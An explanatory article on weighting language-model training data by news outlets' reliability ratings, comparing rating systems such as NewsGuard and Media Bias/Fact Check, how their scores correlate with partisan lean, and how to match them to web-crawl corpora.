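# Weighting training data by news-source reliability, and how the weights track partisan lean

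## What source-reliability weighting is and why political lean enters into it

Source-reliability weighting is a way of choosing text to train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people who assemble the text use published scores of news outlets' trustworthiness to give some outlets a larger share of the text than others, or to exclude some entirely. In the United States and several other countries, right-leaning outlets score lower on average than left-leaning ones, so the selected text tends to lean further left than the text it was chosen from. People disagree about why the scores differ, and what to do about the shift depends largely on the reason.

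### From crawled pages to a corpus

A language model's corpus is the text developers train it on, and for a large model much of that text comes from the web. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive from a nonprofit whose software follows links from page to page and saves copies. The archive for August 2026 holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains.

Most reliability ratings score domains, which are website addresses such as reuters.com. The index that Common Crawl publishes on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, groups every subdomain under its registered domain. This works for a newspaper, whose sections all belong to one publisher, but much less well for a blogging host like blogspot.com, where unrelated people write under the same address.

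Raw web pages are full of menus and advertisements, and many are copies of other pages, so curators clean them in stages. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly typical sequence. They first extract the readable text from each page's code, then drop domains associated with adult content and set aside pages that are not in English. Rules remove boilerplate and repetition, and another filter removes near-duplicates. Two small classifiers, programs that sort documents by their wording, then score the remaining documents, and a document stays if either score is high enough. With the settings the team chose, this last stage kept about 27 percent of the tokens, the words or pieces of words in which developers count training text. The full process yielded 50 billion tokens from one crawl.

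"Quality" has a narrow meaning in this kind of work. Other researchers had trained one of the two classifiers on instructions with answers and on forum explanations, so it favours documents that resemble those. Gowtham and colleagues trained the other to favour documents that resemble the questions in nine standard AI tests. Neither classifier takes as input the publisher's name or any record of whether the publisher's past claims were true, so a fluent hoax can score well.

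A curator who cares about the publisher has to act on the source directly, and the general tool for this is a sampling weight, which sets how often training draws text from one source relative to others. If $n_i$ is the number of tokens from source $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the source's share of the training text is $w_i n_i / \sum_j w_j n_j$. For example, an outlet that supplies 1 percent of the tokens makes up just under 2 percent of the training text if it has a weight of 2 and every other source has a weight of 1.

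An allowlist is a coarse form of weighting that lists permitted domains and gives all others weight zero. To build one from ratings, the curator picks a reliability floor, the lowest score at which a source is included.

### Reliability and partisan lean

Two different measurements of a news outlet matter here, and it is easy to run them together.

A reliability rating scores how well a news outlet meets standards of accuracy and journalistic practice. It applies to the whole outlet, so careful and careless articles on the same site get the same score. Analysts at NewsGuard, an American company that is one of the main suppliers of these ratings, score sources from 0 to 100 on criteria such as whether the site repeatedly publishes false content and whether it discloses its owner. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* reports that the ratings cover more than 35,000 sources.

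Partisan lean is an outlet's position on the left-right scale. Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating organisation, places outlets on a seven-step scale from extreme left to extreme right. Researchers commonly take reliability and lean scores from different organisations. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) used NewsGuard for reliability and Media Bias/Fact Check for lean. Ad Fontes Media produces both scores but bases them on different features of an article. According to its *Certified Reliable News Sources*, the reliability score is based mainly on veracity, expression and the headline or graphic, and the bias score on political position, language and comparison.

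Reliability and political lean are separate measurements, and neither implies the other. A fiercely opinionated magazine can check every fact it prints, and an apolitical local paper can reprint rumours and never correct them. Actual ratings include many such cases. According to Aaron Sibarium's June 2026 Washington Free Beacon article, *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, NewsGuard scores Fox News, a conservative network, 20 points above its left-leaning competitor MSNBC. *News consumption and social media regulations policy* (2021) sorted outlets using Media Bias/Fact Check's labels, and the outlets marked "questionable" ranged from the extreme left to the extreme right.

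Reliability and political lean are defined separately, but they can still be correlated, as height and weight are. The problem for a curator comes from differences in average reliability between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and a few outlets that don't fit the pattern do not remove it.

### A neutral rule with a political result

Suppose a corpus contains 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning news sites, each with the same amount of text. The curator has no political aim and removes every site that scores below 60. Twenty left-leaning sites go, and forty right-leaning ones. The left-leaning share of what remains has risen from 50 percent to 57 percent, although the rule makes no reference to politics. (The figures are invented for the illustration.)

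Twice as many right-leaning sites as left-leaning ones fell below the floor. Two explanations for this both start from the score gap, which is the average reliability score of left-leaning sources minus that of right-leaning ones.

Part of the gap between left and right outlets' scores may come from rater bias, which is the part that would remain if the outlets were equally reliable. Raters might excuse faults in outlets they agree with that they would penalize in others. They might also, without any ill will, have chosen criteria that one side's outlets can meet more easily.

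The other is misinformation asymmetry, a real difference between left and right in how much false or misleading material outlets publish or people share. If right-leaning outlets do publish more of it, a fair rater will give them lower scores on average, and the absence of a gap would be a sign of a flaw in the ratings.

A gap in ratings can reflect both a real difference in reliability and bias among the raters. A 12-point gap could consist of 8 points of real difference and 4 points of bias against the right. It could also be a real difference of 15 points that raters lenient towards the right have narrowed to 12. A curator cannot tell which is the case from the size of the gap alone.

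In the invented example, the left-leaning share of the corpus rises to 57 percent whatever causes the gap in reliability scores, but the cause affects the value of the discarded text. If the whole gap is rater bias, the curator has dropped right-leaning sites in favor of left-leaning ones that were no more accurate, which skews the corpus politically without making it more accurate. If the whole gap is a real difference in accuracy, the rule has worked as intended, and restoring the balance by putting low-scoring sites back would also put false claims back. Even then, an outlet-level rule discards a site's accurate articles along with its false ones, as well as arguments and viewpoints that are neither true nor false.

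Two scores from Sibarium's article illustrate how hard it is to separate the explanations in a single case. NewsGuard gives the conservative outlet Newsmax 20 points out of 100. It says Newsmax has published false claims about health and US politics, enough to fail a criterion worth 22 points. Critics reply that this criterion depends on what an analyst considers seriously misleading, and they point out that China Daily, owned by the Chinese state, passes it and scores 44.5.

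The Washington Free Beacon itself has an 80. It loses 7.5 points for putting its ownership disclosure in its terms of service and 12.5 for its handling of opinion, because it publishes from a conservative perspective without telling readers so. Neither deduction concerns a false statement. Whether the 12.5 points amount to rater bias depends on how NewsGuard treats liberal outlets that are equally quiet about their politics, and one example cannot settle that. (The paper is also an interested party, being both conservative and a subject of the ratings it criticises.)

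### Who uses reliability ratings in AI development

Rating firms have been trying to sell their ratings to AI developers for several years. In February 2023, NewsGuard launched a product for these developers and proposed that they use its ratings as signals in supervised training (NewsGuard, 2023). NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* describes its current offer, which covers both model training and retrieval, where a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. Ad Fontes Media also lists AI training as a use for its scores. Its *B2B Data Products & Licensing* gives starting prices of $3,600 a year for a university or nonprofit that wants only source scores, and $36,000 for a large company. These prices are trivial compared with the cost of training a large model, so price probably isn't what deters developers.

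There is much less evidence that anyone buys outlet reliability ratings to weight or filter training data. No developer appears to have publicly documented using them this way.

Published training recipes rely mostly on text-quality classifiers and sorting by subject. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. Its developers sorted the web text into 480 groups by topic and quality score, then filtered and reweighted the groups. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a model for business use. Its developers cut back what they call low-value news after finding that advertising and lifestyle, entertainment and sports news together made up much of their web text. They also deleted every document that scored below 0.6 out of 1 on a quality classifier, regardless of its publisher's record.

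Some curators do select by source, but for reasons other than reliability. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of about 4.6 million addresses, originally meant for universities. The RefinedWeb team blocked the categories likely to contain adult or malicious content, spam or unstructured text. A public collection with matching category names, Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), includes a "fakenews" category with 1,085 domains, but the team did not list unreliable news among its stated grounds for blocking. *Reading the News* (2026) describes the opposite approach, admitting only chosen sources. Its team trained an existing model further on 21.7 million Swedish articles, all from publications of one company, Bonnier News. This is in effect an allowlist based on the publisher's identity rather than on any rating.

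The commercial developers of the best-known chatbots reveal far less about their corpora, and statements about their use of NewsGuard do not fully agree. McCoole (2023), in *How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data*, a post on NewsGuard's site, named Microsoft's Copilot as the first AI product with access to the data. NewsGuard still lists "top AI companies" among its users. Yet in June 2026 its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told the Washington Free Beacon that AI companies do not license its data on domestic news sites. He said the AI industry had used NewsGuard's data only through a product that the company's *FAILSafe for AI* describes as a database of websites and accounts involved in Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they do not train models on NewsGuard data. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not reply.

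The two mentions of Microsoft in this record are compatible, since Copilot could have consulted ratings while searching the web without the ratings affecting its training text. Skibinski's statement is harder to reconcile with his company's 2023 post. His denial carries some weight because sellers normally want to advertise their customers, but he was answering a hostile reporter and had a motive to play the matter down. A developer could still have used the ratings without disclosing it.

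The clearest working example of a reliability allowlist is NewsGuard's chatbot, NewsGuard AI. Stelter (2026) reported its launch for CNN in *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*. The chatbot draws its answers from about 12,000 sources. Each must score at least 60 points with NewsGuard, which also bars any site that promotes provably false claims or is run by a hostile foreign power. Publishers with strong conservative or liberal views qualify if their facts are accurate. The list determines which sources the chatbot uses when it answers a question, and NewsGuard can change it overnight. A weight applied in training instead affects what the model learns, and changing the list later does not undo that effect.

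Evidence about how source ratings affect a chatbot's answers does not show how they would affect training either. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) reports a test in which the company's analysts gave ten leading chatbots 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations. The chatbots repeated the claims 20 percent of the time, while a model restricted to well-rated sources repeated none. That model also had access to NewsGuard's catalogue of debunked claims, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the ratings. The test also did not involve training a model on reweighted text.

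## Choosing a reliability rating

Reliability ratings do not all measure the same thing. Some organisations score accuracy and little else. Others also give credit for naming the editor or staying near the political centre, so a curator who weights text by their scores rewards those things too, intentionally or not.

### What goes into a NewsGuard score

NewsGuard's analysts judge each site on nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, gives the points for each.

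| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion and is open about any viewpoint it promotes | 12.5 |
| Does not mislead readers with its headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
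| Says who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all of a criterion's points or none. It concedes that this makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable across thousands of sites. A site also gets the points when a criterion does not apply, as with advertising labels on a site that carries no advertising. Satire sites and platforms that mainly host unvetted user posts get a description but no score, so a curator needs a separate rule for them.

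NewsGuard calls any site that scores below 60 unreliable, and many researchers use the same cutoff. The score depends on more than accuracy. A site that publishes serious falsehoods will often lose 40 points, because failing the first criterion is one of the listed reasons for failing the second. If it passes everything else, it scores 60 and still counts as reliable. A site that has published nothing false can lose 45 points over corrections, opinion, ownership, advertising labels and an unnamed editor, which leaves it at 55 and rated unreliable.

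The 60-point line sorts the obvious cases well. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, 88 percent of the sites on an existing list of known fake-news publishers scored below 60, and 99 percent of the sites on an existing list of mainstream outlets scored 60 or more.

A curator who cares only about falsehoods can use the first criterion alone instead of the total score. *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* did this with ratings from 2019 to 2022, identifying 1,546 misinformation sites and 6,499 others. This avoids the opinion criterion, on which the Washington Free Beacon lost 12.5 points. But NewsGuard has since reworded the first criterion. It used to cover repeated publication of false content and now also covers egregiously misleading content, so passes from different years may not mean quite the same thing.

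NewsGuard chooses most of the sites it rates by web traffic, and its staff add smaller ones, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), which summarizes an audit by researchers at that Vienna institute and elsewhere. The auditors searched by hand for missing sites in the United States, Britain and Germany and found almost none with substantial traffic. This is more reassuring for a study of what people read than for a web crawl, which also picks up many sites that hardly anyone visits.

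### Scores that already contain some lean

Media Bias/Fact Check publishes a factual reporting score that runs backwards, with 0 the best and 10 the worst. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the formula, which in symbols is

$$F = 0.40\,C + 0.25\,S + 0.25\,T + 0.10\,B$$

Here $C$ stands for failed fact checks, $S$ for poor sourcing, $T$ for lack of transparency and $B$ for one-sidedness, each scored on the same 0 to 10 scale. In the organisation's own example, an outlet with scores of 4, 6, 7 and 6 gets 5.45 overall, which counts as "Mixed".

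The last term makes political lean part of the reliability score. Reviewers raise $B$ when an outlet favours one side, leaves out opposing views or uses emotional language. The penalty is the same for left and right and adds at most one point to $F$, but that can be enough to change the label. An outlet with 3.6 points from the other three parts is rated "Mostly Factual" if it is perfectly balanced and "Mixed" if it is wholly partisan, even though its factual record is the same. If outlets on one side are more strident on average, or if reviewers merely see them that way, this term will produce some score gap even when both sides are equally accurate.

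The same organisation's credibility rating is easy to mistake for its factual score, but it gives much more weight to lean. An outlet earns up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for being close to the centre, and up to 3 for traffic and age. A new site with few readers and a "High" factual rating gets 6 points and high credibility if it is centrist, but 4 points and medium credibility if it is clearly left-wing or right-wing. The factual score is therefore the better choice for a curator who wants accuracy.

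Taking reliability and lean ratings from the same organisation makes the problem worse. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) took both from Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that AI search linked to more low-credibility sources than traditional search did, and to more right-leaning and centrist sources. These two findings are not fully independent, because both of Media Bias/Fact Check's reliability measures contain some lean.

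The fact-check term, $C$, counts uncorrected failures over the past five years, mostly found by other organisations. It does not adjust for how much an outlet publishes, so ten failures earn the worst score whether the outlet published a thousand articles or a million. Large outlets also attract more checking. For the rest of the score, reviewers must read at least ten headlines and five full stories. The formula applies to sites reviewed since January 2025, so any remaining ratings from earlier reviews use an older method.

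Media Bias/Fact Check had 9,850 live sources in July 2026, according to its *About This Data*. Reviewers find sources through their own research and suggestions from users, who submit right-leaning sites more often. The database is therefore not a representative sample of news sites, and a curator should not treat its average scores as averages for news sites in general.

Ad Fontes Media first rates individual articles. Its *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes panels of at least three analysts, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right, who score each article from 0 to 64. If their scores differ by more than eight points, they discuss the article, and if they still cannot agree, it goes to a second panel. Straight factual reporting gets 48 or more, analysis 32 to 48 and opinion 24 to 32, while a score below 24 indicates a reliability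 problem. An accurate opinion column therefore scores below an accurate news report, which makes sense for a news reader but perhaps not for a curator who wants a model to learn from good arguments.

An outlet's overall score is based on at least 15 articles, which the company picks for their prominence. It gives extra weight to unreliable and strongly biased articles, using a formula it does not disclose. Both choices pull the score towards the outlet's most prominent and worst articles. A training corpus contains the outlet's whole archive, including court reports and weather, and that archive may be much better than the score suggests. The company also has a machine-learning model that scores about 150,000 articles a day from outlets it has already rated, with an average error of about four points against its analysts' scores. This is probably the most interesting product for a curator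 who wants to keep the good articles from a mediocre site.

### How far the raters agree

With so many differences in method, the choice of rater could matter a great deal. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, tested this by comparing six sets of expert ratings, which together covered 11,520 domains:

- NewsGuard, with 8,178 domains
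- a set of 4,767 that Lasser and other researchers had compiled from existing lists
- Media Bias/Fact Check, with 3,216
- the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites
- 283 freely available ratings from Ad Fontes Media
- 60 domains rated for trustworthiness by eight professional fact-checkers

The team rescaled every set of ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair of sets. A correlation of 1 means that two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so raters with different criteria generally put outlets in a similar order.

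They agree much less about levels. Ad Fontes Media gave 29 percent of its domains a score below 0.60, while the fact-checkers gave 80 percent of theirs a score that low. Part of the difference comes from the lists, since 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. But the fact-checkers were also harsher on the same outlets. For example, they gave Breitbart, a right-wing site, 0.18, while Ad Fontes Media gave it 0.51. A floor of 0.60 is therefore stricter under some ratings than others, and a curator who switches raters has to choose a new floor.

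The six sets are also not fully independent, because the Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had given low credibility. To use the index as a rating, the researchers gave every listed site a 0 and every other site a 1. As a result, the conspiracy site whatdoesitmean.com, which is not listed, scores 1 on the Iffy index, compared with 0.11 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.00 from the fact-checkers.

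### Making one score out of six

Lin and colleagues also merged the ratings into a single downloadable score. Most raters had never assessed most of the domains, so the team first had to fill in the missing scores. Suppose a site has a score from Media Bias/Fact Check but none from Ad Fontes Media. A program estimates the missing score from the relationship between the two raters' scores on sites both have rated. It does this for each rater in turn, then repeats the process using the improved estimates. It leaves the raters' actual scores unchanged.

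The researchers ran this procedure with several settings and kept the version in which the raters' scores correlated most strongly. Because that choice favours agreement, the completed table is weak evidence that raters agree. The range from 0.32 to 0.86 comes from the original scores, so the choice did not affect it. In simulations where the team knew the missing values, the procedure recovered them reasonably well. Still, for a site that only NewsGuard had rated, the combined score is based almost entirely on estimates.

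The next step was principal component analysis, a standard way of boiling many columns of numbers down to a few. If $x_{ik}$ is the score of domain $i$ in column $k$, measured from that column's average, the combined score is

$$p_i = \sum_k a_k x_{ik}$$

The method chooses the weights $a_k$, whose squares must add up to 1, so that $p_i$ varies as much as possible across domains. Columns that rise and fall together get large weights, so $p_i$ mainly captures what the raters have in common. This first component accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the completed table. The published score runs from 0 for the worst domain to 1 for the best.

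| Outlet | Combined | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1.00 | withheld | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| New York Times | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Common Dreams | 0.54 | withheld | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Daily Kos | 0.41 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Breitbart | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

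The Reuters figures come from the completed table, so some may be estimates. Liberal sites can also score low, and Daily Kos is rated below Fox News. The raters nearly agree about Fox News, but their scores for Common Dreams, a progressive site, range from 0.03 to 0.75. Ratings can correlate highly across thousands of domains and still differ this much on a particular partisan outlet, where a curator's choice of rating has political effects.

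Political lean also enters the combined score. The analysis used 16 columns of ratings because three of the six sources had rated domains on several dimensions. Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media each contributed one column for unbiasedness and two that blend unbiasedness with accuracy, so an outlet gains by being centrist in six of the 16 columns. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging cannot remove a bias that all the raters share. Finding out whether they share one requires a different kind of test.

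*Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) used the combined score to label 1.4 million articles from 579 rated domains in Common Crawl's news archive. It divided the articles into high and low quality at the median score, 0.83, so a site with the Washington Post's score of 0.82 would fall in the low half. A median split is convenient for training a classifier, but it is a poor reliability floor because it depends on which sites are in the sample.

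### Wikipedia's list and the Science Feedback scores

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of "perennial sources", outlets whose reliability as references they have repeatedly debated. Each entry summarises the discussion and usually gives a verdict of reliable, unreliable or no consensus. The list's advantage is that anyone can read the reasons for a verdict. However, the English list is short, with 685 domains when the nonprofit Science Feedback counted them, and an outlet that nobody disputes may never appear on it.

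Science Feedback used this list as one of dozens of inputs to *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a much larger set that covers 24,118 domains from more than 100 countries. Its staff converted each input to a scale from 0 to 1, with Wikipedia's "reliable" becoming 0.875 and "no consensus" 0.5, and averaged the results for each domain. They also used fact checks of individual pages. Popular sites get more scrutiny (the BBC, for example, appears in the fact-check data more than 100 times), so they divided each site's total by its number of visitors.

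The size and the word "consensus" both need qualification. Science Feedback's technical appendix lists 6,246 domains taken from a ranking of research centres, all rated 1, so a good part of the coverage is not news. The scores of Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media count twice, once directly and once through the combined score of Lin and colleagues. Political lean affects this rating too. One input is the French weekly Courrier International, whose notes on the foreign papers it translates had to be converted to numbers by hand. A paper started at 0.75 and dropped to 0.6 if the note mentioned a clear political alignment, even when the note cast no doubt on the paper's reliability.

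### What happens when scores change

A rating also describes a source at one point in time, while a corpus may take months to build and contain pages spanning twenty years. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) audited NewsGuard in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, which the Complexity Science Hub summarised. They found that scores and coverage had been fairly stable since 2022, especially for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada.

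The database grew from 8,178 domains in late 2022, when Lin and colleagues used it, to about 12,000 by the time of the audit, according to the auditors' conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025). The average score fell over the years because NewsGuard added many untrustworthy sites, not because it lowered existing scores. A site's score changes about once every two years on average, according to the slides. In 2019, News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work* described updates every three months or sooner, but NewsGuard now promises only periodic updates.

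Rare changes in score can still do damage if the curator reduces scores to a yes or no. Suppose an outlet that supplies 10 percent of a corpus slips from 61 to 59, crossing the cutoff. The average score of the text falls by only 0.2 points, but the share of text labeled "unreliable" rises by 10 percentage points. An allowlist would remove that tenth of the corpus.

Fox News's rating has changed in roughly this way. In 2019 it had NewsGuard's green label, which required at least 60 points, but it scored 57 in the data that Lin and colleagues used. An allowlist with that cutoff would include one of the largest conservative outlets in the United States if it were built from the 2019 ratings, but not if it were built from the data in Lin and colleagues' study.

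The auditors found the same effect when they used different versions of the database to measure the links that politicians share. The results hardly depended on the version when they used full scores, but with binary labels, Republicans' links showed a spike in untrustworthy sources after 2020, which the slides give as an example of a distorted trend. An online summary of the audit also describes a German case, in which the measured share of untrustworthy links from the far-right party AfD jumped in one version, almost entirely because the tabloid Bild's score had crossed the threshold of 60.

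NewsGuard has stopped showing readers red and green labels and now displays the exact score, as it explains in *Note to Users*. Researchers who need categories can leave a gap between them. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, sites scoring 30 or below count as low-credibility and those above 60 as mainstream, so an outlet must move about 30 points to switch groups.

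In their slides, the auditors recommend using full scores wherever possible and taking yearly snapshots, with a check for large additions or removals. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on social media, similarly uses a snapshot from September 2024, within the period its data covers. Matching dates is harder for a training corpus. NewsGuard lets a site pass the first criterion if it has published no serious falsehoods in recent months and the old ones are no longer prominent. A good score in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about an article from 2012.

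The average score also varies by country, from 77 in Germany and Austria to 71 in Italy, 65 in France and 57 in the United States, according to the Complexity Science Hub. Using the same minimum score for every country will remove a larger share of American news than of news from the others.

### Which rating for which purpose

| Rating | Size | Access | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
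| NewsGuard | about 12,000 news domains in the audit | paid subscription | criteria and written reports, but few scores in publications |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 9,850 live sources | ratings readable online | formula and a report on each source |
| Ad Fontes Media | 2,952 web and print sources | mostly paid | method and article scores, but not the weighting formula |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,520 domains | free download | data and code, except NewsGuard's scores |
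| Science Feedback | 24,118 domains | free on request for public-interest projects | inputs and conversion rules |
| Wikipedia's English list | 685 domains | free | the editors' discussions |

The combined score of Lin and colleagues is the best starting point for an open project whose corpus other people should be able to rebuild. Its main drawback is that the underlying ratings date from 2022. The team also released the separate columns, so a curator can drop the six that contain unbiasedness and recalculate the first component. I expect the order of most outlets to change little, but the recalculation takes an afternoon and removes one avoidable source of lean.

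A company that can pay and wants current scores will probably prefer NewsGuard, ideally with the results for each criterion as well as the total. It should settle the publication terms before building anything. NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to print only five of its scores, and they had to leave its ratings out of the combined score they released. An allowlist with a cutoff of 60 reveals which side of the cutoff each site is on, so a developer may need permission to publish even that. Academic readers at the University of St.Gallen must complete a data access agreement, and NewsGuard pauses all accounts at the end of each March. The auditors, who had worked closely with the data, say its main drawback is that outsiders can neither reproduce nor validate the ratings.

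Science Feedback's scores suit a corpus with a lot of European text, if the project qualifies as public-interest work. A curator who needs scores for individual articles can ask Ad Fontes Media. Wikipedia's list is too short to weight a corpus but works well for spot checks, because a curator who finds a surprising score can read what Wikipedia's editors said about that outlet.

Whichever rating is used first, the selection is worth repeating with a second one to find the large outlets whose status changes. There will usually be few enough to review by hand.

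## Matching ratings to a web corpus

A rating file lists domains with their scores, and a web corpus is a very large collection of pages with their addresses. Joining the two means looking up each page's address in the rating file. Some addresses match the wrong entry, and most match none.

### From page address to rating

The curator first reduces each page's address to its host name by dropping the path, converting to lower case and removing any leading "www." The addresses in the rating file need the same changes.

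The next step is to find the registered domain, which is not always the last two parts of the hostname. For bbc.co.uk, the last two parts are co.uk, which a huge number of unrelated British sites share. The usual solution is the Public Suffix List, a free list of such endings that volunteers maintain.

Shortening host names too far can also cause missed matches. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) lists go.com as the tenth-largest domain in OpenWebText, an open copy of the web text used to train OpenAI's GPT-2, with 48,000 documents. Disney owns go.com, and ABC News publishes at abcnews.go.com. If the rating file lists abcnews.go.com, a curator who has shortened the address to go.com will miss the rating. It is safer to look up the full host name first, then remove one part at a time from the left until something matches or only the registered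 domain remains.

A single rating is of little use for blogging platforms such as Tumblr, Blogspot and Medium, which are among the most common sites in OpenWebText. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022), a study of US politicians' communications, removed social media platforms and search services before matching links to NewsGuard. A curator can likewise treat platform pages as unrated, unless the ratings file lists a particular writer's subdomain.

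The last step is to pick a rating from the right date. Strict date matching reduces coverage. According to Lühring and colleagues, NewsGuard had 2,375 sources in March 2019 and 12,288 in September 2024, so a page from 2019 may come from a site that NewsGuard rated only years later. Matching is also imprecise because Common Crawl records when it fetched a page, which can be long after the page was published. Since the auditors got stable results from full scores whichever version they used, one recent snapshot is probably good enough for sampling weights. For an allowlist, large outlets near the minimum score are worth checking by hand in several snapshots.

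### How much of the corpus has a rating

Coverage has two versions, and they can differ enormously. If $C$ is the set of domains in the corpus, $R$ the subset with a rating, and $n_i$ the number of tokens from domain $i$, then

$$c_{\text{domains}} = \frac{|R|}{|C|} \qquad c_{\text{tokens}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} n_i}{\sum_{i \in C} n_i}$$

Reliability ratings cover very few of the domains in a web corpus. For *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) built monthly maps of the links between websites from Common Crawl's data. Each map had 45 to 51 million domains after the team dropped those with fewer than three links. The maps are larger than the crawl itself, probably because they can include sites that the crawler found links to but never visited. If all of NewsGuard's roughly 12,000 domains appeared in a map of 50 million, they would make up 0.024 percent of it. NewsGuard's advertised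 figure of 35,000 is not much use here because it includes television, podcasts and social media.

Ratings cover a larger share of tokens than of domains because a few sites supply most of the text. In OpenWebText, 1 percent of the domains supplied 75 percent of the documents. But that corpus comes from pages that were popular links on Reddit, and a general crawl contains much less news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus that developers often use for training. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting supplied 0.26 percent of its tokens in 2025.

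Match rates are much higher on social media than in a web crawl, so they are a poor guide to how much of a crawl the ratings will match. NewsGuard's ratings matched 16 percent of the posts with links in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, and between 20 and 60 percent of the links from members of Congress, depending on the period. People share a lot of news on social media, whereas the web is full of shops and software manuals.

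Ratings coverage is more useful when measured among news sites, because other sites, such as recipe sites, don't need a news rating. Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, of which 3 billion are news, and 2 billion of those come from rated outlets. Coverage is 2 percent of the corpus but 67 percent of the news. To calculate the share of news, the curator needs a way to identify news sites, such as the content categories from the internet company Cloudflare that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used. Coverage is also worth reporting by language and country, because it can be high overall even when one language has almost no ratings.

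### What to do with unrated news sites

Dropping every unrated news site keeps out unknown hoax sites, but it also removes county weeklies, Kenyan dailies and small socialist or libertarian magazines. NewsGuard rates nearly all the busiest sites in the countries its auditors searched by hand, so the missing outlets are mainly small. Foreign outlets are also more likely to be missing, since 76 percent of NewsGuard's sources are American. An allowlist therefore favours large American publishers, whatever its effect on the balance between left and right.

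Giving unrated sites a neutral weight keeps small outlets in the corpus, but it also keeps unknown hoax sites. An unrated hoax site then gets more weight than a mediocre newspaper with documented faults, and a publisher with a terrible score can escape it by moving to a new domain.

It is also unclear what score counts as neutral. The average NewsGuard score fell from 71.8 to 63.6 as the database grew between 2019 and 2024. If the original sites kept their scores and none left, the added sites must have averaged about 62. Unrated sites could be worse still, or NewsGuard's staff may have sought out unreliable sites to add. A neutral score slightly below the rated sites' average seems a reasonable guess.

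A list of sites known to be unreliable can reduce the damage from neutral weighting. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) provides a free list of 2,672 domains and the code to rebuild it. Nearly all of the listed sites have known problems, so a site's absence from the list means its reliability is unknown. The list combines the Iffy index of unreliable sites with OpenSources, a set of 825 domains from 2016.

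Half the domains in CRED-1 fall into a "mixed" category with a base score of 0.5. Loth and colleagues put sites in this category if OpenSources had labelled them "bias" or "political". A curator who wants to block falsehoods without penalising opinion should therefore use only the "fake", "conspiracy" and "unreliable" categories, which hold 1,235 domains.

### Predicting the missing scores

The remaining option is to train a model on rated sites and use it to estimate ratings for the others. Kondrup and colleagues did this with the 11,520 domains that have the combined expert score, using 60 percent for training, 20 percent for tuning and 20 percent for the final test.

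Their best method describes each site with two lists of numbers. A text model produces the first from the content of sample pages. A second network produces the other from the site's position on the link map, by repeatedly combining information from sites up to three links away. A small neural network takes both lists, averaged over three months, and outputs a score from 0 to 1. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual scores on the test sites in December 2024.

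| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Guessing the average score for every site | 0.167 |
| GPT-5-mini, given only the domain name | 0.162 |
| GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 |
| LightGBM, a standard method, using link features | 0.145 |
| Links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 |

The paper's main result is a drop in error from 0.162 to 0.107. The 0.162 baseline is weak because GPT-5-mini, which produced it, barely beat a constant guess and, without web search, declined to rate about 19 percent of the sites. The 0.107 error is about a quarter lower than that of LightGBM, the best existing method in the test.

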